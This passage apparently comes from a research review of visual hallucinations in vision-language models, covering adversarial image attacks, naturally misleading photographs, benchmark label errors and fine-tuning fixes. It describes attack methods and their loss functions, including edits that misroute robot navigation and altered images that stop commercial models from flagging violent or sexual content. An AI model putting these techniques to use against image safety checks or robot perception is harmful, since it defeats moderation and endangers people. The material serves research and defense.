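Each victim model wrote a one-sentence caption and answered three questions that referred to the object without naming it. A judge gave 1 point if the answer mentioned only the replacement, 0 if it mentioned only the original, and 0.5 otherwise. The table gives the average scores. M-Attack was the strongest competing method.

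| Model | Captions, M-Attack | Captions, V-Attack | Questions, M-Attack | Questions, V-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.370 | 0.504 | 0.363 | 0.453 |
| InternVL2 | 0.405 | 0.536 | 0.409 | 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.483 | 0.560 | 0.398 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.668 | 0.475 | 0.597 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.567 | 0.411 | 0.560 |

*V-Attack* reports an average improvement of 36% over earlier attacks. This is a relative gain, and it matches only the question scores, which rose by 0.149, from 0.411 to 0.560. Caption scores rose by 0.117, a relative gain of 26%. The comparison with M-Attack is also slightly unfair, because M-Attack is designed to replace whole scenes. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, V-Attack's caption scores at 16/255 were 21% to 30% higher than those of an attack on all patch features that used the same surrogates and crops.

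These averages, which the paper calls success rates, don't give the share of attempts that succeeded, because an answer that mentions both objects or neither earns half a point. An average of 0.560 could mean that 56% of answers were full substitutions and the rest were failures, or that 12% were full substitutions and 88% earned half a point. For GPT-4o's captions, the share of full substitutions could be anywhere from 34% to 67%.

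The half points do at least reflect the attack rather than ambiguous answers the models would have given anyway. AttackVLM's text-based version had almost no effect and scored no more than 0.051 on any model, so ambiguous answers must have been rare when the attack didn't work.

The effect can be uneven, even for a single image. After the researchers changed a picture of bananas to suggest apples, a model captioned it as a cut apple on a table. Asked what was casting a shadow on the table, it answered that it was an apple. But it mentioned a leaf when asked about the elongated item in a bunch, and said bananas when asked what kind of fruit was grouped together on the table. The last two questions hint at the original object ("elongated", "bunch", "grouped together"), which may have helped the remaining evidence for bananas outweigh the change.

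V-Attack also worked on the commercial models of late 2025, with varying success. It scored 0.534 on captions and 0.405 on questions against GPT-5, and 0.453 and 0.440 against Gemini 2.5. Against Claude 4 it scored only 0.263 and 0.217, so at most about a quarter of Claude 4's captions could have been full substitutions. Its highest caption score in this group was 0.589, against OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one case, o3 output a plan to identify an animal by its biological features, reasoned for 12 seconds, and misidentified the dog as a cat.

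### Adding an object where there was none

V-Attack replaces one object with another, such as a dog with a cat, which is a different task from adding a cat to an empty lawn. It redirects evidence that the image already contains. Its location step locates an existing object, and its scoring gives only half a point to an answer that mentions both the cat and the dog. An attacker who wants to add an object has to create the evidence in background patches and keep everything else recognisable, but has no source object to erase. Erasing the source object was the harder half of the task for output-space attacks.

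AdvEDM (Wang et al., 2025) attacks VLMs that make decisions for robots and vehicles. One variant removes a chosen object from what the model perceives, and the other adds a new one. Both try to preserve the rest of the scene. A robot's instructions describe the task and the setting, so if the whole scene changes, the model's answer may no longer make sense and the robot may do nothing. A single false object in an otherwise correct scene is more likely to produce a valid but wrong plan.

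The 2024 navigation study by Islam and colleagues shows how one false sighting can affect a robot's whole journey. The robot receives a command that refers to a series of landmarks, and a vision-language model looks for them in images of the area. By making a few images match the wrong landmarks, the researchers could send the robot along a very different route of their choosing. The planning worked as designed but started from false information about where the landmarks were.

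Targeted hallucinations can also keep a model from recognizing an image's real content. Nie and colleagues used O-Attack on images with violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content and asked commercial models whether each image was unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unaltered images and 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models explained their answers by describing harmless scenes. For violent images, these included people walking near a wall and a decorated kitchen.

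All of these attacks alter digital images, so the attacker must change the picture before the model receives it. That is easy for someone who uploads a photograph to a website, especially since ordinary JPEG compression removes little of the effect, but much harder with the live camera feed of a moving vehicle.

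## Hallucinations that ordinary photographs trigger systematically

Some ordinary photographs make a VLM report an object that is not there, so an attacker does not always need to alter an image. Photographs that resemble them often cause the same error. In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein automatically searched billions of web images for such photographs. For three open models, they found about 950,000, in more than 19,000 groups of similar images.

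### What makes an error systematic

An error is systematic if it occurs far more often in a group of similar images than elsewhere, even if it is rare overall. Suppose one model wrongly reports a microwave in 5% of all photographs, regardless of what they show. Another does so in only 0.1% of all photographs, but in 60% of those that show a bread bin on a kitchen counter. Only the second model's error is systematic, although the first model makes the error fifty times as often.

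To test whether one kind of photograph systematically triggers a hallucination, a researcher can describe that kind, collect new photographs that fit the description but lack the hallucinated object, and compare the model's error rate on them with its rate on other photographs that lack the object. A few similar failures are not enough evidence, because anyone who looks through enough errors will find some that look alike.

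A benchmark of randomly chosen pictures can easily miss errors of this kind. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, studied visual cues that mislead VLMs, such as a bird feeder with no bird. They relate the overall rate of false reports, h, to the rates with and without the cue:

h = (1 − β) h_without + β h_with

On COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.6 falsely reported an object in 21.8% of images with a strong cue and 2.7% of images without it, averaged over many objects. If β, the share of object-free images that contain the cue, were 1%, the overall false-report rate would be 2.9%, so a random sample would give almost no sign that the cue matters.

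### Searching for photographs that mislead a model

DASH starts from an object's name and searches for photographs in which a particular VLM reports that object when it is absent. Augustin and colleagues applied it to PaliGemma-3B, an open model from Google, and to two versions of LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6). DASH finds candidate photographs in two ways.

In DASH-LLM, a language model writes short descriptions of scenes that suggest an object but don't contain it, and the system retrieves matching photographs that might mislead the VLM. This works well for associations that people also make, but it can't find errors triggered by scenes that the language model wouldn't describe.

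DASH-OPT needs no guess about the scene. It generates an image and adjusts it until the VLM answers "yes" to a question about the object while an object detector finds no such object. The detector is a separate network that locates named objects in pictures. Two losses express the two requirements:

L_VLM = −log p_VLM("yes" | x, object)

L_det = −log(1 − p_det(object | x))

Here x is the generated image, p_VLM is the probability that the VLM answers "yes", and p_det is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The search minimizes the sum of the two.

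The detector loss stops the generator from just drawing the object. For example, a picture of a real leopard might get a "yes" probability of 0.99 and a detector confidence of 0.9, so its losses would be 0.01 and 2.30. A misleading picture with a "yes" probability of 0.9 and a detector confidence of 0.05 would have losses of 0.11 and 0.05. The misleading picture has a much lower total loss, so the search moves towards pictures like it.

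The first loss is the same kind that an output-space attack uses, but DASH-OPT adjusts the numbers that steer an image generator instead of individual pixels. It can therefore only produce images that the generator can make, which makes it hard for the search to succeed by adding faint noise.

DASH then uses the generated picture to search for real photographs that resemble it, whereas GHOST, a later method, keeps the generated image as its end product. DASH retains a retrieved photograph only if the VLM reports the object and the detector does not. For each photograph that passes, it retrieves more images that look similar and applies the same two checks. This second round helps separate systematic errors from isolated failures, which would have few similar images that also fail.

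Finally, DASH clusters the remaining photographs by visual similarity, which it measures with DreamSim, a metric trained on human judgements.

The photographs in a cluster produce targeted hallucinations without an attack, in the sense that they are unaltered but the experimenter chose the false object in advance. They also show that optimization against a VLM can uncover weaknesses that affect natural images. This is evidence that some induced and natural errors have a common source, but only for errors caused by what a picture visibly shows. It does not cover perturbations too faint to see, because a real photograph that resembles the generated image would not contain them.

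### Fireboats, beads and the human check

The search covered 380 objects. On average, there were about 50 photographs per cluster and 17 clusters for each combination of object and model.

Some clusters are easy to explain. One links fireboats with water cannons, which fireboats carry, so the two often appear together in photographs and captions. Li and colleagues measured the same co-occurrence effect for dining tables, but the clusters here cover a much wider range of objects.

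Other clusters are puzzling, such as one that links beads with leopards, which rarely appear together and have no obvious connection in meaning. A spotted texture might be responsible, but that is a guess. Clusters like this are a good reason to search by optimization as well as by asking a language model, because a language model would be unlikely to suggest testing a question about leopards on photographs of beads.

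The method's main weakness is the detector. If it misses an object that is in the photograph, a correct "yes" from the VLM counts as a hallucination. *DASH* reports that people checked a sample of the photographs, found the object in 5.2% of them and judged another 7.8% ambiguous. If the sample is representative, about 49,000 of the 950,000 photographs contain the object and about 74,000 are ambiguous, which leaves more than 800,000 clear hallucinations.

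The size of a cluster doesn't show how often the model fails on similar images, because a cluster contains only the photographs on which it failed. A cluster of 50 photographs could be most of the similar images that DASH examined or a small fraction of them. The clusters are still strong evidence that an error recurs.

### Label errors in POPE

Labels are also a problem for POPE, the usual yes-or-no test for object hallucination. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), two members of the same group, re-annotated all 500 of POPE's COCO photographs. Two people had to agree on whether each object was visible, absent or ambiguous.

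In POPE, 9.3% of the questions labelled "yes" concerned an object that was not in the picture, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The ambiguous cases were typically like teddy bears labelled as bears. The "no" labels were more accurate, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of those errors involved objects that are easy to overlook, such as people in the background or behind glass.

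The wrong "yes" labels matter most for research on hallucination, because hallucinations that match them are scored as correct. A model that mistakes parsley for broccoli, for example, gets credit on POPE for answering "yes". On the random split, correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of false reports for most of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. For Ovis2-4B, the number rose from 24 to 49.

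The corrections also changed the ranking. With the original labels, the 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 had the highest average F1 score and the 78-billion version came twelfth. With the corrected labels, the 26-billion version fell to tenth and the 78-billion version rose to second. The smaller model answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%, so the faulty labels favoured the model that answered "yes" more often.

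When a system is accurate, errors in a benchmark's labels can outnumber the system's real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that lets a VLM agent answer after a single look at the image when that answer seems reliable. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of these quick answers were wrong. After the labels were corrected, 137 of those counted as right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 remained as clear errors.

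Even with correct labels, POPE is not a hard test, because many models still confirm more than 90% of the objects that are present and deny more than 90% of those absent. Neuhaus and Hein therefore recommend supplementing it with DASH-B, a benchmark of harder photographs from the DASH search.

### Do the same photographs mislead other models?

DASH-B contains 2,682 photographs of 70 objects. Half of the photographs came from the DASH pipeline and lack the object in question, while the other half contain it, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Augustin and colleagues tested 18 models. The table compares some of their results with the accuracy that Neuhaus and Hein measured on POPE with corrected labels.

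| Model | POPE accuracy, corrected labels | DASH-B accuracy | Absent objects denied | Present objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 91.6% | 77.5% | 57.3% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 94.9% | 74.1% | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.6% | 71.7% | 47.2% | 96.2% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 93.3% | 69.8% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 94.1% | 68.9% | 40.9% | 96.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Llama | 90.5% | 65.2% | 37.0% | 93.4% |
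| PaliGemma-3B | 92.3% | 62.0% | 26.4% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Mistral | 91.9% | 61.7% | 30.1% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna | 92.0% | 53.7% | 10.4% | 96.9% |

These nine models score within five points of one another on POPE but are spread over 24 points on DASH-B. LLaVA-1.6 with the Vicuna language model answered "no" for about 90% of the absent objects in POPE but only 10% of those in DASH-B.

Part of that drop comes from how the photographs were selected. DASH keeps only photographs that cause errors in the model used for the search, so PaliGemma-3B and the LLaVA models it used were bound to do badly. Results for models not used in the search are more informative. InternVL2.5-26B still reported 42.7% of the absent objects, and Ovis2-4B reported 69.0%. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI and the best of the 18, reported 23.0%. The errors evidently transfer between models from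 different developers, although the photographs for 70 objects may not represent those found for all 380.

The language model clearly influences the result. The three LLaVA-1.6 versions start from the same CLIP encoder but have different language models, and the share of absent objects they correctly reported as absent ranges from 10.4% to 37.0%. This comparison is not entirely fair because the DASH search used only two of the three models. The share also rose from 26.4% for PaliGemma-3B to 40.9% for PaliGemma2-3B, which starts from the same SigLIP encoder but has a newer language model. Differences in training may account for some of that gain.

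The encoder's contribution is harder to isolate. The 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 correctly denied the presence of absent objects ten percentage points more often than the 8-billion-parameter version. Its encoder is much larger, but so is its language model. CLIP-blind pairs show that an encoder alone can cause a model to confuse photographs, but DASH-B's results do not show how many of its photographs mislead models for that reason.

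Increasing model size alone does not solve the problem. The 26-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5 share the larger encoder, but they denied the presence of only 57.3%, 54.8% and 50.3% of the absent objects, respectively. With 1,341 photographs, each figure has a margin of error of less than three points, so the decline from the smallest of the three models to the largest is unlikely to be chance.

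Models that deny more absent objects can also miss more real ones. PaliGemma2-10B denied 7.1 points more of the absent objects than PaliGemma2-3B but confirmed 5.2 points fewer of the present ones, so its overall accuracy was only 0.9 points higher. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision denied 60.2% of the absent objects, more than any version of InternVL2.5, but missed almost 10% of the real ones. A high denial rate may therefore mean that a model recognizes objects more accurately or just that it answers "no" more often.

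### Newer scores and attempts at fine-tuning

Newer models are not consistently better. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on DASH-B before and after fine-tuning. Its method, FINER-Tuning, uses questions with one false detail, such as a "chrome bumper" on a car whose bumper is yellow, and trains the model to prefer an answer that corrects the detail over one that accepts it. The training also includes questions with no false detail.

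| Model | POPE, corrected labels, before | DASH-B, before | DASH-B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.4% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 91.5% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 92.3% | 58.0% | 57.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 91.8% | 55.8% | 61.3% |

Before fine-tuning, InternVL-3.5-14B was only 5.8 points above chance on DASH-B, about 16 points below the 71.7% that the older and smaller InternVL2.5-8B scored in the tests by Augustin and colleagues. The two studies may have used different settings, but the gap is large. OmniLMM-12B, an open model from 2024, scored 79.0%, higher than all four models in the table even after their fine-tuning. These are all small and mid-sized open models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading commercial systems of late 2026 would perform.

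In *DASH*, Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on photographs that the search had found with that same model, and this reduced its object hallucinations. Fine-tuning suits a systematic error because the search supplies many examples of the mistake to be corrected.

A model trained on photographs where the right answer is "no" can become reluctant to say "yes". When Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL-3.5-8B to imitate correct answers, using only the questions with a false detail from their own training data, its accuracy on POPE with corrected labels fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. Adding questions without a false detail brought it back to 92.2%. Preference training reached 93.1% even without those questions, so the damage depends on the training method as well as the balance of examples.

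Training that reduces other kinds of hallucination may not reduce the ones these photographs trigger. RLAIF-V, which trains a model on feedback from other AI models, lowered OmniLMM-12B's hallucination rate on a benchmark of free-form answers from 34% to 29%. On the 2,682 photographs in DASH-B, however, the model's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.0% to 76.3%.

### Visual cues that raise false reports

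DASH finds groups of misleading photographs but does not identify what in them misleads the model. SpurLens, which Hosseini and colleagues first released as *Seeing What's Not There*, starts from possible causes. For each object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear near it, and unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself, are removed through further questions. For each remaining thing, an object detector then ranks photographs without the object by how clearly that thing appears in them.

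The VLM answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking (the top 100 and bottom 100 for COCO). For each object, the researchers kept the cue with the largest difference in false reports between the two groups. Comparing images with the cue to images without it tests directly for systematic errors. The table gives averages over the objects.

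| Model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Qwen3.5, which dates from February 2026, had the lowest rates on COCO but the highest on ImageNet. The table can't be used to rank the models because the cue for the same object may differ from model to model. It does show that a cue can multiply the rate of false reports while the model still answers correctly most of the time, so an error can be systematic without occurring in every image of the group.

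Keeping the largest difference exaggerates the effect, because some differences will be large by chance. The researchers measured this for a related problem, the failure to recognize a real object when its usual surroundings are missing. On COCO, the best of 16 random rankings gave a gap slightly more than half as large as the one SpurLens found. They report no such check for hallucinations.

Chance probably explains much less there, because models rarely make false reports without a cue. If a model made false reports in 3% of images and cues had no effect, the difference between two groups of 100 images would typically vary by about 2.4 percentage points. The largest of 16 to 32 such differences would then be around four or five points, far below the 19 points for LLaVA-1.6 on COCO.

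A second experiment avoids the selection problem by using Spurious ImageNet, an existing collection of photographs that contain misleading cues for 100 kinds of object but not the objects themselves. On 75 of these photographs per object, the four models tested falsely reported the object about five to eleven times as often as on random ImageNet pictures. LLaVA-1.6 did so on 12.5% of the Spurious ImageNet photographs and 2.2% of the random pictures, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 3.2% and 0.3%. These ratios are the study's best evidence that cues cause false reports, though the two sets of pictures may also differ in other ways.

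Cues and clusters overlap only partly. A language model can guess the link between a feeder and a bird, or between a fireboat and a water cannon. SpurLens would probably miss the link between beads and leopards, as DASH-LLM would, because a language model is unlikely to guess it.

Hosseini and colleagues also removed real objects from photographs by deleting their patches before the encoder processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the deleted object in 35.3% of COCO images with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without one. These rates are much higher than for ordinary photographs, and the researchers suggest that this is because the models had not encountered such incomplete images in training. Another possible reason is that the gap reveals the object's outline, since the remaining patches keep their positions. The difference between images with and without the cue is more informative than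 the rates themselves.

Warning LLaVA-1.6 about a specific misleading cue reduced its false reports on images with that cue only from 12.5% to 9.5%. A general instruction to look carefully and ignore misleading backgrounds raised them to 24.6%. Having the model describe the image before it was asked the question reduced false reports the most, to 5.6%, but also lowered its recognition of real objects in unusual surroundings from 85.2% to 72.0%. The same trade-off appears in DASH-B.

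If warnings don't help, the problem may start before the language model. To test this, the researchers averaged the patch vectors from Qwen2-VL's encoder and trained a simple classifier on them for each of 15 objects. Like the full model, the classifiers recognized an object less often when its usual surroundings were missing, and by a similar amount on average. But the objects most affected in the classifiers were not reliably those most affected in the full model. The correlation was only 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero for 15 objects. The encoder evidently carries some of the bias, but a similar average drop is weak evidence that it explains the model's behaviour. The experiment measured missed objects, so it doesn't show whether invented ones also begin in the encoder.

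## Natural-looking images built to trigger a chosen hallucination

Pixel attacks alter an image too faintly for most people to notice, while DASH looks for unaltered photographs that mislead a model. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) chooses the false object in advance, as an attack does, but edits the photograph in ways people can see. In one example, several VLMs correctly answer that a photograph of a banana on a plate contains no knife. In the edited version, the banana's stem resembles the edge of a knife, and all of the models report one.

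If a visible, fairly natural cue can trigger a chosen hallucination, deliberately induced hallucinations start to look much like the errors that ordinary photographs cause. But the model is hallucinating only if the object it reports is absent from the image. If a stem is made to look more and more like a knife, for example, the image may eventually show a knife.

### Searching among embeddings

GHOST uses Stable Diffusion unCLIP, an image generator conditioned on the CLIP embedding of a whole image. Changing the embedding changes the generated image, so GHOST can search for a misleading embedding and then render it. However, the VLM under test can't process this embedding because it takes a sequence of visual tokens from its own vision encoder.

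A small network called the mapper translates between the two. It copies the CLIP vector once for each token position, attaches a learned vector specific to that position, and passes each pair through the same few layers. In training, the researchers run photographs through both encoders and minimize the squared difference between the mapper's tokens and the real ones:

L_align = ‖Π(c) − V(x)‖²

Here c is the CLIP embedding of photograph x, Π(c) is the mapper's output, and V(x) is the output of the VLM's own encoder.

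The mapper loses detail because a single CLIP embedding can't determine hundreds of tokens. Different pictures can have nearly the same embedding, and a squared error favours the average of their tokens. To measure how much detail is lost, the researchers had GPT-4 rate each model's answers against COCO's labels, first with the real tokens and then with the mapper's. The rating fell from 89.6 to 68.1 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 84.9 to 46.3 for LLaVA-1.6. A poor mapper wastes effort but can't create a false success, because the final test runs the finished picture through the VLM's own encoder.

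The search starts from the original photograph's embedding, c₀, and adjusts c to minimize

L = −log p("Yes" | question, Π(c)) + λ_clip cos(c, c_object) + λ_reg ‖c − c₀‖²

The logarithm term falls as the VLM becomes more likely to answer "Yes" when asked about the object. The cosine term penalizes similarity to the object's embedding, c_object, which combines phrases such as "a photo of a knife" with real captions that mention knives. The squared distance term keeps the result close to the original photograph.

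For Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, λ_clip is 15 and λ_reg is 10. If the original photograph has a "Yes" probability of 5% and a similarity of 0.20 to "knife", its loss is 3.0 + 3.0 + 0 = 6.0. An embedding with a "Yes" probability of 80%, the same similarity and a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 0.2 + 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.2. An embedding that reaches 95% by encoding an actual knife might have a similarity of 0.30 and a squared distance of 0.2, for a loss of about 6.6, which is worse than the original photograph's.

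The search succeeds when the "Yes" probability reaches 80% and gives up after 100 steps.

### Rendering and filtering the picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step. Starting from pure noise would produce a new scene, so GHOST adds only some noise to the original photograph, and the generator removes it guided by the new embedding. This mostly preserves the layout but changes details. The average SSIM between the edited and original images is 0.61, compared with 0.23 when the generator works from the original's embedding alone. The altered images in the Janus attack scored above 0.88, so GHOST's edits are far easier to see.

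The finished picture passes only if the VLM reports the object and the object detector OWLv2 gives the object a confidence below 0.5. If the picture fails, GHOST renders the embedding again with different noise, up to four times in all (five for GLM-4.1V-Thinking).

The researchers tested ten kinds of object, including knives, boats, clocks and vases. For each one, they started with COCO photographs whose labels did not include the object and kept the 1,000 that CLIP rated most similar to its name. They then dropped any in which the VLM already reported the object.

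| Model | Photographs edited | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4% |

Suggestive starting photographs make GHOST's task easier but aren't required. It succeeded with Qwen2.5-VL in 309 of 784 cases using randomly chosen photographs and four of the objects, although the researchers had to allow larger edits. It succeeded in 28% of cases on ten kinds of object from another collection, ObjectNet.

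A single rendering works much less often than you would expect from the table. For Qwen2.5-VL, GHOST rendered 31,081 pictures, and about 9% succeeded. The detector rejected nearly as many, and most of the remaining four fifths failed to make the model report the object. Evidently, much of what the search achieves in the embedding is lost when the picture is rendered.

GLM-4.1V-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, so GHOST optimizes a token in that reasoning and influences the answer only indirectly. In one example, the model identified an elephant-shaped ornament as a figurine, not a vase. After the image was edited, its reasoning alternated between accepting and rejecting the sculpture as a vase, and its final answer was "Yes". The extra reasoning did not prevent the error, but the alternation could also mean that the edited sculpture did look somewhat like a vase.

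### Is the object really absent?

Forty people viewed a sample of the successful images, 500 for Qwen2.5-VL and 500 for LLaVA-1.6, and judged whether the object was in each picture. They answered "No" in 86.3% of responses for Qwen2.5-VL and 89.0% for LLaVA-1.6.

These are shares of votes, and each image received only about three. The 13.7% of "Yes" votes on the Qwen2.5-VL images could mean that about one image in seven got a "Yes" from everyone who judged it, or that as many as 44% of the images got a single "Yes". Some votes may also have been mistakes. The researchers included control images meant to contain the object, and people answered "Yes" to those 91.2% of the time. They included none known to lack it, such as the unedited photographs, so the study can't show how often people report an object by mistake.

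Other detectors also flagged objects that OWLv2 did not. In a test with five kinds of object, the researchers discarded an image if any of four detectors gave the object a confidence of at least 0.5. GHOST's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was 22.7% with this filter, compared with 31.8% calculated from the main experiment's figures for the same five objects. The stricter filter removed almost 30% of the successes. Some of the removed images probably didn't contain the object, since detectors can also mistake a knife-like stem for a knife.

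Removing 13.7% of the successes would lower the main result for Qwen2.5-VL from 29.9% to about 26%, and removing 30% would lower it to about 21%, so most of the effect would remain in either case. The result for GLM-4.1V-Thinking is less certain because nobody judged its images. The researchers also used a weaker penalty against the object's own embedding for that model, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 15. However, the OWLv2 detector rejected similar shares of the images made for the two models, 9.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking and 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, so there is no sign from these rates that the weaker penalty led to many more real objects.

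For some images, the right answer depends on how the question is interpreted. Qwen2.5-VL correctly found no boat in a photograph of a kitchen area. In the edited version, it reported the interior of a boat, citing a steering wheel, a sink and cabinets. If the edited image does show the inside of a boat, "Yes" is a defensible answer to whether there is a boat, though many people would say "No" because they can't see one from the outside. Another edit turned a room with a cat and some suitcases into what the model took for the inside of a bus.

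Yazdan Parast and colleagues also applied GHOST to five statements about attributes and relations, including that a vase is transparent and that a boat is near the shore. The average success rate was 32.2%. They used no detector for these statements and report no human check, so an edit could count as a success without causing a hallucination if it made the statement true, for example by redrawing an opaque vase as a clear one.

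### Why the comparison with DASH is weak

The researchers also ran DASH on 118,000 COCO photographs and report a success rate of 0.1%, compared with roughly 30% for GHOST. The abstract of *GHOST* puts earlier methods at around 1%. The 0.1% and 30% figures measure different things, because GHOST edits every photograph in its pool until the image misleads the model or the attempts run out, while DASH can only find photographs that already mislead the model. DASH's creators built it to search billions of photographs.

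COCO is poorly suited to that search. In *DASH*, Augustin and colleagues compared some of the misleading web photographs they had found with the most similar images in COCO, and PaliGemma answered correctly on the COCO images. In one of the web photographs, the model had mistaken colourful wellington boots for an apple. Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge that DASH was not designed to maximize the number of hallucinations, and say they used COCO because they had no access to a search index for the web collection.

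The denominator is also misleading, because DASH never shows most of the 118,000 photographs to the VLM. With its usual settings, it first retrieves up to 1,000 photographs per object, or up to 10,000 for ten objects. The 57 hallucinations that the text-based version found for Qwen2.5-VL would be about 0.6% of 10,000.

Ordinary COCO photographs mislead the model more often than the low yield suggests. Before any editing, Qwen2.5-VL reported the object in 577 of the 10,000 photographs selected for GHOST. Some of those reports were correct, because COCO's labels miss some objects. When Augustin and colleagues checked 137 supposed false reports by PaliGemma on POPE, the object was present in 25.5% of cases and the answer was ambiguous in another 22.6%. If the same shares apply here, about 300 of the 577 were real hallucinations, roughly three times as many as both versions of DASH found for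 the same model.

The human checks are not equivalent either. DASH's checkers could call an image ambiguous, while GHOST's could answer only "Yes" or "No" and presumably answered "No" for some ambiguous images. GHOST's images are therefore probably less clean than DASH's, although Yazdan Parast and colleagues treat the shares judged free of the object as comparable (86% to 89% for GHOST and 87% of DASH's sampled images). DASH also rejects a photograph when the detector's confidence exceeds 0.1, a much stricter limit than 0.5.

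GHOST takes about 10 seconds per image, while DASH takes 50 to 60 seconds to generate each image it uses in its search.

### Transfer to other models

Most of the images that misled one VLM also misled others. The table gives the share that produced a false report.

| Model tested | Images made for Qwen2.5-VL | Images made for LLaVA-1.6 | Images made for GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 50.5% | 63.8% |
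| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 42.8% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 65.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% |
| Aya 32B | 71.1% | 54.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.2% | – | 57.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 72.0% | 50.5% | – |

These rates cover only images that had already succeeded on the model they were made for. If the tested images were typical of all the successes, about 20% of the photographs edited for Qwen2.5-VL produced an image that misled both that model and GPT-4o.

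The researchers filtered out photographs that had misled the source model before editing, but they don't report whether the other models had been right about the originals. Some of the transfer could therefore be errors that those models already made before editing. LLaVA-1.6 hallucinated the object in 1,214 of the 10,000 original photographs. Even if all of these were among the 2,816 successes for Qwen2.5-VL, they would make up only 43% of those successes, whereas 62.2% misled LLaVA-1.6 after editing. The same calculation for GLM-4.1V-Thinking gives at most 39%, compared with 72.0%. The true overlap is probably much smaller, so the edits must have caused most of the transfer to these two models. There is no such baseline for GPT-4o.

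Images that contain the object could also inflate the hallucination rates. If GPT-4o had correctly reported the object in 13.7% of the images, matching the share of human "Yes" votes, it would still have hallucinated in about 61% of the remaining images.

DASH's photographs transfer between models much less well than GHOST's images. Of the photographs DASH found for LLaVA-1.6 with the Mistral language model, only 14% to 15% also misled Llama 3.2, compared with 49.7% of GHOST's images for the same pair of models. The two sets cover different objects, which may explain some of the gap. GHOST's images may also contain shapes that resemble the object more closely, which would make them more effective on every model and harder for people to judge.

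### What the visible cues have in common with natural ones

GHOST's images probably don't work through the faint pixel patterns that drive an ordinary attack. The optimization doesn't edit pixels directly, and the generator redraws the picture from an embedding that another encoder produced. A pattern tuned to the quirks of the VLM's own encoder would be unlikely to survive the redrawing. The high transfer rates are also consistent with this, since imperceptible changes computed on a single encoder usually transfer poorly. And as the search raises the "Yes" probability, the pictures show more of the misleading content, such as vase-like structures where there is no vase.

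A direct test would be to cover the banana's stem and ask about the knife again, or to paste the stem into another photograph. The researchers report neither test. They also don't report how often a model hallucinates when the generator redraws a photograph from its original embedding, so it is unclear how much the redrawing alone contributes. Redrawing can't explain all of the hallucinations, because embeddings optimized to a higher "Yes" probability produced misleading pictures more often.

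The examples seem to involve two kinds of cue, shape and association. The banana's stem is shaped like part of a knife, so a vision encoder might confuse it with a real one. The ship's cabin suggests a boat by association, as a kitchen suggests a microwave. GHOST doesn't separate the two or count how often each occurs. *HII-DPO* (2026) isolates association by masking an object out of a photograph and keeping the result only if the VLM repeatedly mentions something that isn't there. The error must then come from the surrounding scene or the model's priors.

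GHOST shows that a cue people can see is often enough to produce a chosen hallucination, but not that such cues are common outside the laboratory. Unlike DASH, GHOST doesn't search for real photographs that cause the same error, and bananas with blade-like stems may be very rare.

### Training on the misleading images

Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 1,500 GHOST images labeled "No" and 1,500 generated images that contained the object, labeled "Yes". Using generated images for both answers prevented the model from learning to answer "No" whenever a picture looked artificial.

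| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, random split | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| CHAIR_s (lower is better) | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| CHAIR_i (lower is better) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Similarity to human captions | 72.8 | 71.5 |

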